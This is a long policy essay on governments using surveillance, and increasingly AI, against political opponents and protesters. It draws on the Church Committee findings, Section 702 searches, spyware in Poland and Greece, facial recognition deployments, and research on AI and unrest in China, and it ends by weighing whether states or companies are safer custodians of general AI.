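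SHAMROCK is the most useful of the four programmes for thinking about AI, because a change in technology widened it. The Army started it in August 1945 to keep its wartime access to foreign governments' telegrams. For years, people sorted the paper tapes and microfilm by hand, and witnesses told the Church Committee that the volume would probably have stopped anyone from picking out messages by their content. RCA Global, one of the three telegraph companies involved, then moved to magnetic tape. By 1964 the NSA could sort RCA's traffic electronically, so it could pull out the telegrams of any American on a watch list. The committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* explains that the companies never learned that the NSA was reading their American customers' messages.

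An agency that now holds a large store of messages, lawfully collected for a foreign purpose, is in roughly the NSA's position just before the tapes arrived. General AI would let it read and understand the whole store without anyone having to approve new collection.

The watch lists had started small, covering travel to Cuba and threats to the president. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA for signs that foreign governments were controlling peace groups and "Black Power" organisations, a request that one senior NSA official remembered as unprecedented. The FBI supplied about 950 of the roughly 1,200 American names that followed. The lists included members of radical groups, celebrities and ordinary protesters. The NSA intercepted messages about a peace concert, a magazine correspondent's report from Southeast Asia, and a pro-war activist's invitations to speakers for a rally. The Church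 Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for, or control of, the dissidents.

In 1969 the NSA gave the work a codename, MINARET, and a written charter. The charter extended it to Americans whose activities might lead to civil disturbances, even without a foreign link, and required staff to keep the NSA's name off the reports. Most of the intercepted messages were personal and innocuous. The committee concluded that the NSA hid the programme so carefully because it involved American citizens.

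MINARET also outlasted a court ruling that cast doubt on it. In June 1972 the Supreme Court held in the *Keith* case that the president could not wiretap domestic groups without a warrant, even to protect national security. The NSA kept using its watch lists for another year. Then a criminal case threatened to expose the lists, and the government dropped the prosecution to keep them secret. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA in October 1973 that the lists were of questionable legality. The committee pointed out that even then no statute expressly forbade them, so the executive could have ordered the NSA to start again at any time.

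### Presidents of both parties

Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's let government agencies handle what the Church Committee called essentially political intelligence, and some encouraged it. Roosevelt, a Democrat, had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Harry Truman, also a Democrat, received inside information on labour unions' negotiating plans and journalists' publishing plans. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, received reports on Eleanor Roosevelt's political and social contacts with foreign officials. Under John F. Kennedy, the FBI wiretapped a congressional staff member, a lobbyist and a law firm. Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI for checks on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election, and received reports from electronic surveillance at that year's Democratic convention. Nixon's wiretaps gave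 the White House political and personal information unrelated to national security, including some about a Supreme Court justice.

Filing the names on hostile telegrams is less serious than checking up on an opponent's campaign staff, which is a very clear case of political targeting. But the list shows that Nixon was not an aberration, because the capability passed from one incumbent to the next and each used it.

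A programme could also run for decades without any president attending to it. SHAMROCK lasted through six presidencies, but Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, testified that as far as he knew, no president after Truman had been aware of it. Because it never needed renewal, no one had to consider whether it should continue.

### Who refused, and who complied

Forethought's argument about AI and coups depends on officials sometimes refusing to cooperate. A few officials did refuse in these years, but their refusals didn't always achieve much.

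The best-known case is the Huston Plan. In June 1970, Nixon asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency how they could get better intelligence on domestic dissenters. A White House aide, Tom Charles Huston, turned their report into recommendations. He proposed that the agencies monitor Americans' international communications, step up electronic surveillance, open mail, break into dissenters' homes and watch more students, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Nixon approved the plan on July 14, and the White House recalled it on July 27.

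J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, was the main obstacle to the plan. *Spying on Americans* (National Security Archive, 2020) describes how the agencies' report treated the existing restrictions as excessive, but the FBI added footnotes objecting to each method of collection. The FBI objected to opening mail because it was illegal and word of it would probably leak. Hoover then took his objections to the attorney general, John Mitchell, who advised Nixon to drop the plan.

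Hoover seems to have objected to the Huston Plan largely because the FBI would be blamed if it came out, not because he was a defender of civil liberties. The FBI was still running COINTELPRO in 1970, and he closed it only in April 1971, after burglars had taken files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent them to newspapers. Even then, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, he left room for similar operations case by case. His refusal to support the Huston Plan had some effect, but the agencies carried out several parts of it anyway. They sent the NSA more American names, the CIA went on opening mail, and the FBI lowered the minimum age of its campus informants. The agencies had never told Nixon that the mail opening and watch lists he was being asked to approve already existed.

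In September 1972 John Dean, the White House counsel, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Johnnie Walters, a list of about 490 staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who, like Walters, was a Nixon appointee. Shultz told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and in 1973 gave it to Congress's joint tax committee, whose staff found no evidence that the IRS had singled out the people on it. Between 1969 and 1973, however, the IRS built intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups and opened tax investigations for political reasons. The one list that Walters and Shultz stopped was easy to recognize as political, because it came straight from the White House in an election year.

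When Army officers first asked ITT for its telegrams in 1945, an ITT official "very definitely and finally refused". The officers then won over Western Union, returned to ITT, and suggested to a vice president that the company wouldn't want to be the only one not cooperating. ITT's president agreed that same day, on condition that the attorney general found the programme legal. The companies' own lawyers had advised against taking part. The episode resembles Naunihal Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers go along because they expect everyone else to.

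Officials are also better placed to refuse when they have a law to cite. In January 1973 the CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, advised that his agency might be breaking the law by listening to calls between the United States and South America for drug investigators. The work was law enforcement, which the CIA's founding statute forbade, and the CIA stopped. The NSA, which had no founding statute, only secret directives, kept listening for the drug investigators until June. A lawyer in an agency exempt from a law can't cite it and has to argue from prudence or conscience, and may well lose.

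Compliance was much more common than refusal. The man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful or ethical, because "we were just naturally pragmatic". Huston testified that nobody had told him the plan's burglaries and mail opening should not go ahead because they were illegal.

The people who refused were mostly near the top, where they could see what a programme was for. The couriers who carried SHAMROCK's tapes didn't know what the NSA did with them. Replacing workers like these with AI would prevent fewer refusals than Forethought's argument might suggest, but it could still prevent many disclosures. For example, in January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, revealed in a magazine article that the Army was watching civilian politics across the country.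 The Church Committee later estimated that the Army's files covered about 100,000 Americans.

### Searches under Section 702

The United States passed new surveillance laws after these scandals, and a special court now reviews some of the agencies' work. Section 702, one of the most disputed of these laws, lapsed in 2026. It let agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including messages from Americans who talked to them. FBI staff could search the communications they had received for a particular American, without a warrant, if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

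Many of their searches did not meet that standard. In an April 2022 opinion, published in May 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described searches for more than 130 people arrested in connection with the protests over George Floyd's murder, and for people suspected of taking part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. An analyst also ran a single batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said a foreign power had targeted the campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had close enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that opposes these warrantless searches, says members of Congress, journalists and political commentators were also searched for without good reason.

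Most press reports on the court's opinion led with a figure of 278,000 improper searches. This is the number of searches that broke the rules, not the number of people, and one batch job can add thousands. The headline of Fox News' *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers 278,000 times* puts them all in 2021, which the opinion does not support. Reuters reported that they took place over several years, while other outlets gave 2020 and early 2021. The 278,000 can't be divided by the nearly 3.4 million searches for Americans that the FBI ran in the year to November 2021 to conclude that 8% were improper, because the two figures cover different periods. More than half of the 3.4 million came from one investigation into foreign hacking of critical infrastructure.

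These searches seem more likely to reflect carelessness with a tool that made searching too easy than political targeting. The court found a breach of the search standard, not an attempt to help the party in power, and the people searched held opposing political views. The search of donors comes closest to targeting, since their names were on the list because they had supported a candidate. An analyst who could search 19,000 donors at once by mistake could also have done it on purpose, and the search would have looked much the same in the log.

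In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its systems to require staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The number of searches fell by 94%, to about 204,000 in the year to November 2022, Fox News reported. According to official reports, it was about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. An internal FBI audit found that 96% of searches met the standard after the changes, compared with 82% before, and the court cited a rate of about 98% in 2023. If 2% to 4% of searches were improper, that would be 4,000 to 8,000 of the 204,000, but only one or two hundred at the 2024 volume. The totals also depend on what the FBI logs as a search. In 2024 the Justice Department learned that a filter in one FBI system let staff pick out messages with particular people without recording a search.

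Officials defended the programme as effective, saying it had helped them find Ayman al-Zawahiri, the al-Qaeda leader killed by a US drone in 2022, and warn American companies that foreign hackers were inside their networks. They also argued that searching for an American's name was often the quickest way to find the victim of a plot. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, agreed in 2023 that Section 702 was valuable, but its majority said the government had offered little to justify the FBI's millions of searches for Americans.

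### Poland, Greece and Britain

Researchers at the Citizen Lab in Toronto found that someone had used Pegasus spyware to hack the phone of the Polish politician Krzysztof Brejza 33 times between April and October 2019, while he was running the opposition's campaign for that October's parliamentary election. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets its operator access nearly everything on a phone and switch on the microphone. Polish state television broadcast doctored versions of messages from Brejza's phone. A Polish Senate committee concluded in 2023 that the state's use of Pegasus had been illegal and that the election had not been fair.

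That finding needs some caution because the opposition controlled the Senate. Adam Bodnar, justice minister in the government that took office afterwards, reported in 2024 that the security services had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That total includes people suspected of serious crimes, so it is not a count of political victims. In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, which had no stake in Polish politics, ruled that Poland's surveillance law itself violated the right to private life because its safeguards were too weak.

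The Greek state has admitted wiretapping an opposition politician, but whether it also used spyware is disputed. In 2022 a routine check by the European Parliament's technicians found that the politician, Nikos Androulakis, a member of that parliament, had received a link carrying Predator, another spyware program. It then emerged that the Greek intelligence service had tapped his phone by conventional means in 2021, around the time he was running for his party's leadership. The prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, called the tap legal but wrong, and the head of the service resigned. The data protection authority identified dozens of Predator targets, some of whom the intelligence service had also been tapping. In 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence that any state agency had used Predator, but critics think the overlap in targets is too large to be chance.

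Greece also shows how a government can stop people from finding out that it tapped their phones. In 2020 the journalist Thanasis Koukakis asked the communications privacy authority whether the state had tapped his phone. In March 2021, before he had an answer, parliament barred the authority from telling people about taps ordered for national security, and applied the ban to past cases. Greece's highest administrative court ruled the ban unconstitutional in 2024.

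Britain's case involved little technology. After a violent demonstration against the Vietnam War in London in 1968, the Metropolitan Police set up a squad of officers who lived undercover among activists, often for years. Over the following decades they reported on more than a thousand groups, including campaigns by the families of people who had died in police custody or whose murders the police had failed to solve. Some officers deceived women into long relationships. The squad continued under both Labour and Conservative governments, and the Home Office funded it directly for its first two decades.

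Activists began to uncover the system in 2010, when one of them found a passport in the real name of Mark Kennedy, an officer from a later unit. Sir John Mitting, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, reported in 2023 on the squad's work up to 1982. He concluded that the squad's ends had not justified its means, and that it would have ended quickly if the public had known its methods. Kennedy had deceived a woman named Kate Wilson into a relationship, and in a separate case in 2021 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that the police had violated her human rights, including her rights to free expression and assembly.

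### How the targets widened

Most of these programmes began in response to a real threat. The United States had riots and bombings in the late 1960s, and hostile states had spies there. Officials then had to decide who might be connected with the threat, and they could stretch almost any definition to cover more people. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the oldest large civil rights organisation in the country, for more than 25 years to see whether it had connections with the Communist Party, although a report in the first year found that it tended to avoid Communists. Army agents attended a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because a local dissident might be there. When one FBI field office concluded that an adviser to King was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating because there was no substantial evidence that he was anti-Communist.

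Huston told the Church Committee that the danger was that officials would start by targeting bombers, then move on to people carrying picket signs, and finally to anyone with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker on their car. The cost of sending people to watch others in person once slowed this expansion. In a random sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases, 83% involved informants and only 5% electronic surveillance. If AI makes surveillance cheap, officials have less reason to leave out someone they are unsure about.

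Because the surveillance was secret, its targets couldn't object as it widened. The Church Committee contrasted this with earlier abuses such as the detention of 120,000 Japanese Americans in the Second World War. The detention was far more brutal than most of what the committee investigated, but it happened openly, under orders that people could challenge in court.

Discovery of these abuses depended heavily on luck. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO, a newspaper exposed the CIA's domestic spying, and Mark Kennedy was found out through a passport. The improper searches under Section 702 were an exception, because oversight worked as intended: government reviewers found them in the FBI's logs and reported them to a court. In Poland and Greece, experts found traces on the victims' phones. A general AI that searched data the government already held would leave no trace on anyone's phone, so outsiders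 would have to rely on the government's own logs or on a staff member who talks.

### How far the record can be trusted

Historians can count only the abuses that were discovered, and the US government destroyed or withheld records that could have revealed more. The NSA destroyed its watch-list reports from 1967 to 1969 under a rule that it kept papers for only five years. In 1973 it destroyed all its material on the drug watch list, well before the rule required. It assured the Church Committee that it had examined every document on SHAMROCK, but in March 1976, as the committee's report was going to press, it announced that a lower-level employee had been holding a file on the programme. *White House Efforts to Blunt 1975 Church Committee Investigation into CIA Abuses* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2015) recounts how Ford's White House withheld sensitive intelligence from the committee, an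 effort led by Dick Cheney. The Rockefeller Commission, which investigated the CIA within a year of the Church Committee, concluded that some of the agency's domestic activities were plainly unlawful. It found no evidence that the CIA had targeted Americans in the drug monitoring, but the Church Committee then obtained a CIA memorandum that contradicted this finding.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because inquiries look for abuses and nobody keeps a matching count of lawful operations that did some good. The Church Committee accepted that intelligence work had prevented bombings and uncovered foreign spies. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, told it that his agency's intercepts had helped to prevent a major terrorist attack in the United States, although an FBI official said that the names his bureau supplied had produced very little. The broadest programmes look hardest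 to defend on results. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI opened more than 500,000 investigations of people and groups who might try to overthrow the government, and prosecutors brought no cases under the main laws that were supposed to justify them. Without a count of all lawful and unlawful uses, nobody can say what share of surveillance was abusive, then or now.

Reforms make the old cases a poorer guide to the present. After the Church Committee, both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, the attorney general issued guidelines for FBI investigations, and a 1978 law required court orders for most national security wiretaps inside the country. Nothing on the scale of COINTELPRO has come to light in the United States since. Better concealment of later programmes may be part of the reason, but the reforms probably explain more, given how much the agencies' own reviewers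 have since reported to the courts.

Spying on opponents also did not reliably keep anyone in power. Johnson dropped his re-election campaign in 1968, Nixon resigned in 1974, and Poland's governing party won the 2019 election but lost its majority in 2023. All of them still relied on human analysts, had limited time, and faced institutions that could eventually expose the spying.

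## AI that governments already use on critics and protesters

Police forces and security services now have software for some of the work that human analysts used to do, such as picking faces out of crowds, tracking cars by their licence plates and flagging people as suspicious. Governments in both democracies and autocracies have used such systems on protesters, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. Some cases rest on detention counts, audits or procurement records, and others on a campaign group's claims. A few of the most alarming accounts are hypothetical.

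### Facial recognition at protests

The clearest case is Moscow, which introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system in the metro, as a quicker way to pay fares. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites a finding by the Russian monitoring group OVD-Info that by 2022 police had detained 141 residents for protesting after Sfera identified them. Many people who had protested before also said police arrested them just before big public holidays, when no protest had begun. If these accounts are right, the arrests were political targeting, because police picked people for having protested and had no new conduct to investigate.

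A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle, store and share biometric data, but it exempts intelligence, national security and other law enforcement work. The exemption in the EU's AI Act is narrower, because the Act still applies to ordinary police.

Hungary's government banned Pride events in 2025, saying that it wanted to protect children, and wrote into law that police could use facial recognition to identify anyone who took part. Participants risk fines and organisers up to a year in prison, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition the latest weapon against civil society*, published by an international alliance of civil society groups. CIVICUS Lens also expected the issue to feature in a dirty election campaign the following year. That is a judgement about the government's motives, and it is harder to prove than what the law contains. Using facial recognition to fine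 someone under this law would count as a "lawful use" of the technology, even though human rights treaties protect peaceful assembly.

In India, after leaked exam papers set off mass youth protests, police sent vans with 360-degree cameras to scan the crowds and flag anyone whose face matched an entry in police databases. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* reports that activists have asked the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court to declare the surveillance unconstitutional, order the police to destroy the data and set clearer limits on the technology, but the courts have yet to decide.

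Thirteen British police forces use vans with live facial recognition cameras to look for people on watchlists, and the Home Office promotes the vans as a way to catch serious offenders. The Metropolitan Police in London reportedly scanned around 1 million faces between January and May 2025 (Privacy International, 2026). The country's first permanent facial recognition cameras went live in Croydon, south London, in October 2025. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, from INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, points out that no primary legislation specifically authorises police use of the technology, and that the watchlists have included children as young as 12. A government consultation on a legal framework ran until February 2026, and the police kept using the cameras in the meantime.

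CIVICUS lists Britain, Hungary and the Netherlands among the European countries that use facial recognition at protests. That is far from evidence that British police choose which marches to scan based on the marchers' politics. But University of Essex auditors, cited by Sania and colleagues, found that officers had wide freedom to decide what use was proportionate. If officers did start to choose by politics, a court would have to rely on general human rights, equality and data protection law to stop them.

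Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’*, published in October 2026, collects many more cases. Its chapter on facial recognition covers Britain, Brazil, and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and its chapter on spyware includes the Polish and Greek affairs. In a summary published by EDRi, *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, Privacy International explains that the report also gives examples of governments that ban face coverings at protests so that cameras can identify people. The group's definition of authoritarian use is much broader than political targeting and includes making the surveillance of whole communities seem normal. Some of the technologies, such as tools that copy the contents of a phone, don't need AI. A country's inclusion therefore doesn't mean that its government has used AI on its opponents.

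Police also use what they collect at protests to prosecute people. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* found cases in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas. Defendants often couldn't learn how the police had obtained the evidence or who else had seen it, and some evidence that might have helped them could be lost.

### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Sania and colleagues wanted to know which features of an AI system help a government to act in authoritarian ways, and they expected the answer to differ between democracies and autocracies. They picked six systems that met four conditions:

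1. There was credible evidence that the system used machine learning or other advanced statistics.
2. It did surveillance, predictive policing or information control.
3. The systems came from countries with different kinds of government, as rated by the research institute V-Dem and the campaign group Freedom House.
4. Enough public information existed in English to follow the system from the first idea to its current state.

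They then compared the systems across ten stages of development and use, drawing on audits, tenders, leaked screenshots, official statements and press investigations. Four of the systems belong to countries that V-Dem rates as democracies, and two to countries it rates as autocracies.

| System | Where | What it does | Official reason | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read licence plates for police, businesses and residents' associations | Public safety | Still expanding |
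| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passers-by with police watchlists | Public safety | Still expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged welfare applications for possible fraud | Fraud detection | The city dropped it after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identifies suspected militants as military targets | Security | Reportedly out of use, but unconfirmed |
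| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Pools personal data and flags people to the police | Security | Still expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Easier fare payment | Still expanding |

They link six features to authoritarian practice, and found them in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations:

- Overreliance on automation. Lavender gave its operators the option of leaving the decision to the software.
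- Mass collection and centralisation of data. IJOP combines medical, utility, location and phone data on Xinjiang's Uyghur minority.
- Use of civilian or military infrastructure for a new purpose, as when Moscow's police used a fare system to find protesters.
- Gaps in oversight and regulation, such as the Russian exemption for security work.
- Users who ignore the rules. American police must record why they search Flock's data, but often write something too vague for an auditor to check.
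- Harm to protected groups. In tests, SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others.

The study is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a measure of how often AI leads to repression. Sania and colleagues had no comparison group of systems that governments used responsibly, and they left studying the features that restrain misuse for later work. They acknowledge that six cases can't support broad generalisations. Several of the systems also have little to do with political opponents. SlimmeCheck looked for welfare fraud, and Lavender picks targets in a war.

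The kind of government may also matter more than their conclusion suggests, because it affects what happens after a system goes wrong. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, found it biased and worse than the existing process, and dropped it. In Xinjiang, officials used IJOP to send people to detention and re-education camps. But democracies don't always correct their systems, since Flock's network and the British fleet of vans keep growing despite years of criticism.

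### Observers of immigration enforcement in the United States

In the winter of 2025–26 the federal government sent large numbers of immigration officers to Minnesota in what it called Operation Metro Surge. Residents followed the officers' cars, filmed arrests and protested. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that officers could not detain or tear-gas peaceful protesters and observers (McAvoy and Karnowski, *Judge rules feds in Minneapolis immigration raids can’t detain or tear gas*, Associated Press, 2026). The judge also held that safely following officers at an appropriate distance does not by itself give them reasonable suspicion to stop a car (*Judge partially blocks Operation Metro Surge tactics against protesters in Minnesota*, JURIST, 2026).

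This was an injunction in an ongoing case, and it dealt with force and traffic stops, not surveillance. It is still relevant to the surveillance, because if following officers at a safe distance is lawful, an agency that identifies and records people for doing so comes at least close to political targeting.

Several Minneapolis residents told NPR that federal agents had addressed them by name or mentioned their home addresses. In one recorded encounter, an agent told an observer that they were now in "a nice little database" of "domestic terrorists", according to HBCTV, which summarised NPR's investigation in March 2026. The remark is not strong evidence that such a database exists, because the agent may have been trying to frighten the observer. Agents were reportedly using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, but they could also have learned a driver's name from an ordinary licence-plate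 check.

HBCTV also reported that the photojournalist Rob Levine is suing over a federal rule that bars people from flying drones near the government's vehicles. His lawyer argues that drone operators can't know in advance whether an unmarked federal vehicle is nearby. Exempting governments from a limit on general AI would create a similar but larger imbalance between the government and the public.

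Federal agencies also buy data that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get extended records of a phone's location from the phone company, but companies sell location data gathered in other ways. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Jason Koebler of 404 Media calls such purchases "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". The purchases are well documented, but agencies' use of the data on particular protesters is less so.

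The strongest claims about such use come from Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, published by the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which is campaigning for privacy laws in the state. Epstein argues that location data makes it easy for agents to track people as they protest or observe immigration officers. Epstein also alleges that the data companies Palantir and Babel Street use machine learning to pick out "suspicious activity", including criticism of the Trump administration. Press reports describe one of the tools, Palantir's ELITE, more clearly. It maps possible deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. ELITE is a tool for finding immigrants, and its existence doesn't establish that agents have used it on critics.

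The government can punish foreign critics for their opinions much more easily than citizens, because it has wide legal discretion over visas. Under its "catch and revoke" programme, the State Department uses software to screen visa holders' social media, and it has extended social media checks to student visa applicants. The administration says it is looking for supporters of terrorism. Epstein says this in effect screens immigrants by their political expression, and Amnesty International has warned that the software threatens pro-Palestinian students.

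Epstein expects the government to use the same methods on citizens, and cites National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which President Trump issued in September 2025. Its stated aim is to counter domestic terrorism and organised political violence, but Epstein reads it as an instruction to investigate activists, donors and civil society groups, mainly on the left. The claim that agencies will use Palantir's and Babel Street's databases to carry it out is a prediction.

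Flock's licence-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and many belong to businesses and residents' associations that have no legal training and little oversight. Sania and colleagues found that local officers have shared the data informally with federal agencies, which lets those agencies get around state laws that restrict such sharing. They cite a November 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, into police who used the network to watch protesters and activists. No single agency runs the whole network, so a court or legislature that wants to stop an abuse has no obvious body to give the order to. Flock can't detect when a user abuses the system.

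### Unrest and facial recognition in China

These cases cannot show whether the technology reduces opposition. The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government contracts. The incidents included protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. The researchers identified the contracts in which police and other public security bodies bought from facial recognition companies.

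The researchers first found that unrest led local governments to buy more of the technology, mostly in the following quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 incidents in a quarter, was associated with an increase of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases, or roughly 0.7 more contracts. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 when the researchers considered only unrest they could predict from the weather. Local governments also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

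It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. The researchers used the weather to get around this. On days with unrest somewhere in China, weather such as thunder in another place helps predict whether that place will have unrest too. They then checked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

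A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut the number of extra incidents from such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no significant difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect either, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments.

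The main result is less certain than it looks from the headline number. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the simplest analysis, and at the 5% level when the researchers control for differences in population. Although the weather is random, places chose whether to buy AI, so those that bought it may also have changed their policing in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several alternative explanations, including police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion, and found that they didn't account for the effect. They don't argue that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

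Later work mostly supports them. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, used 8.2 million street-view images to map China's surveillance cameras and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres and may have moved some of them slightly further away. The paper's explanation is that people avoid cameras they can see, while facial recognition lets the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. The city-level result is a correlation, so it doesn't rule out other causes, but the paper reaches the same conclusion about cameras and software from different data.

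Earlier research on surveillance and protest was inconsistent, according to the same paper, partly because it treated cameras and algorithms as one technology. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes the broader objection that the political effects of AI depend heavily on a country's institutions and civil society. Fewer protests also don't mean fewer opponents, since people who stay at home because of the cameras may dislike the government just as much as before.

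Beraja and colleagues also found that local police hired significantly fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits went into desk jobs. This is some of the only direct evidence for Forethought's argument that AI can replace the people a government needs for repression. But the software seems to have both replaced patrol officers and created work for people who could interpret its results.

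### From narrow systems to general AI

Almost all of these systems do one task, and people do the rest. A camera van can match a face to a name on a watchlist, but someone has to put the name there, and an officer has to decide whether to stop the person.

Human review has a discouraging record as a safeguard. The Israeli army says that analysts check the targets chosen by Lavender, its AI targeting system, against international law and its own rules. Press investigations found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was male, even though the system was wrong about 10% of the time. In Xinjiang, the police surveillance platform IJOP gathers data with advanced computer vision but uses simple rules to flag people for detention, and the police still detained people it flagged. Sania and colleagues conclude that governments can use AI in authoritarian ways without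 highly capable models, so a limit on general AI would not have prevented most of these abuses.

General AI would matter most for connecting the steps, from reading a group's messages to drafting the grounds for an arrest. There is much less public evidence that governments use language models or AI agents this way on domestic critics than that they use facial recognition. The Intercept reported that the US Defense Department, an exempt kind of agency, used Anthropic's language model Claude in bombing Iran, but that was in a foreign war. Epstein's allegation about Palantir and Babel Street concerns machine learning, which includes many techniques besides language models.

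*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how a government might combine surveillance tools against protesters. In its scenario, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas, supposedly to look for foreign interference in politics. After months of posting, the personas are trusted enough to join the Signal and Telegram groups where people organise protests against immigration raids. Agents match the members' usernames to purchased data and load their faces into recognition systems before the protests begin.

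Ball, a journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA, says this is hypothetical but argues that all the technology for it exists. It is easy to believe that AI could read and match the data. According to Ball, the NSA struggled to show Congress what its mass collection had achieved, and its one success was detecting an $8,500 donation to the Somali terror group al-Shabab. It had far more data than it could analyse, and language models are good at that kind of analysis. Infiltration is less certain, because some activists admit only people they have met, and an AI persona can't attend a meeting or move in with an activist, as Britain's undercover officers did.

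## Whether states are safer custodians than companies

Private companies build the most capable AI models and sell police and security services much of the software those services use on critics. A limit on general AI that exempted the state would make the government the only lawful custodian, meaning the body that controls access to a general AI system and decides how people may use it. Supporters of such an exemption would have to believe that a government is a safer custodian than a company. Whether they are right depends partly on the danger they have in mind, because the custodian best at protecting the system from foreign spies may also be the most likely to use it against political opponents.

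### The case for states

The argument for trusting states has five premises:

1. Voters chose the government and can replace it.
2. A constitution limits what the government may do.
3. People whom the government wrongs can take it to court.
4. A state can protect a general AI system from thieves better than a company can.
5. A state has no product to launch ahead of a competitor, so it can take its time.

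The electoral mandate is the most attractive of these in principle. Somebody has to decide whether an army lets software choose its targets, and it is hard to defend leaving that decision to an unelected chief executive. But elections also give incumbents a motive for abuse, because losing the next one may end their careers. A company could sell the opposition's campaign plans, but a president might use them to win another term. Voters also can't punish abuse they don't know about, and a government can classify how it uses the system.

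Constitutional limits often bind governments more tightly than companies. The First Amendment stops the US government from punishing people for their opinions, but it doesn't stop a private company from closing a critic's account. However, officials are the first to decide how these limits apply to them, often in secret. The NSA kept using its watch lists of Americans for a year after a Supreme Court ruling cast doubt on them. Governments also need tighter limits because they can do more harm than a company, which can expose someone's private life but can't imprison them for it.

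Courts can order a government to stop, as judges did in Minnesota and Greece. But a victim has to know enough to sue, and courts tend to defer to the executive on national security. They are also slow. If prosecutors charge an opposition candidate six weeks before an election, an acquittal the following year doesn't undo the result.

States can protect a general AI system from theft with guarded sites, counter-intelligence services and legal powers to vet staff. But the NSA, which had all of these, lost a large collection of documents to Edward Snowden in 2013 and some of its hacking tools to a group called the Shadow Brokers, which began publishing them in 2016. Strong security also makes political abuse harder to expose, because the rules that keep spies away from the system also keep out auditors, reporters and opposition legislators, and can make it a crime for an employee to tell anyone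 about an abuse.

The fifth premise is only half true. A state project avoids commercial competition, but states race each other, and the original Manhattan Project was such a race. Incumbents also face election deadlines.

The last two premises, security and patience, are mostly reasons to expect fewer thefts and accidents. The other three are supposed to protect political opponents, but they all assume that elections and courts will keep working, and an incumbent who used general AI against the opposition would weaken those institutions. So the case for states is weakest on political targeting, even if it is fairly good on other dangers.

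### The case for companies

A company can close its critics' accounts, sue them or campaign against them, but it has no police and can't search their homes, tax them or charge them with a crime. It usually has rivals too. If one of five AI companies secretly adjusted its model to favour a political party, its customers could move to the other four, which would have a strong incentive to publicise it.

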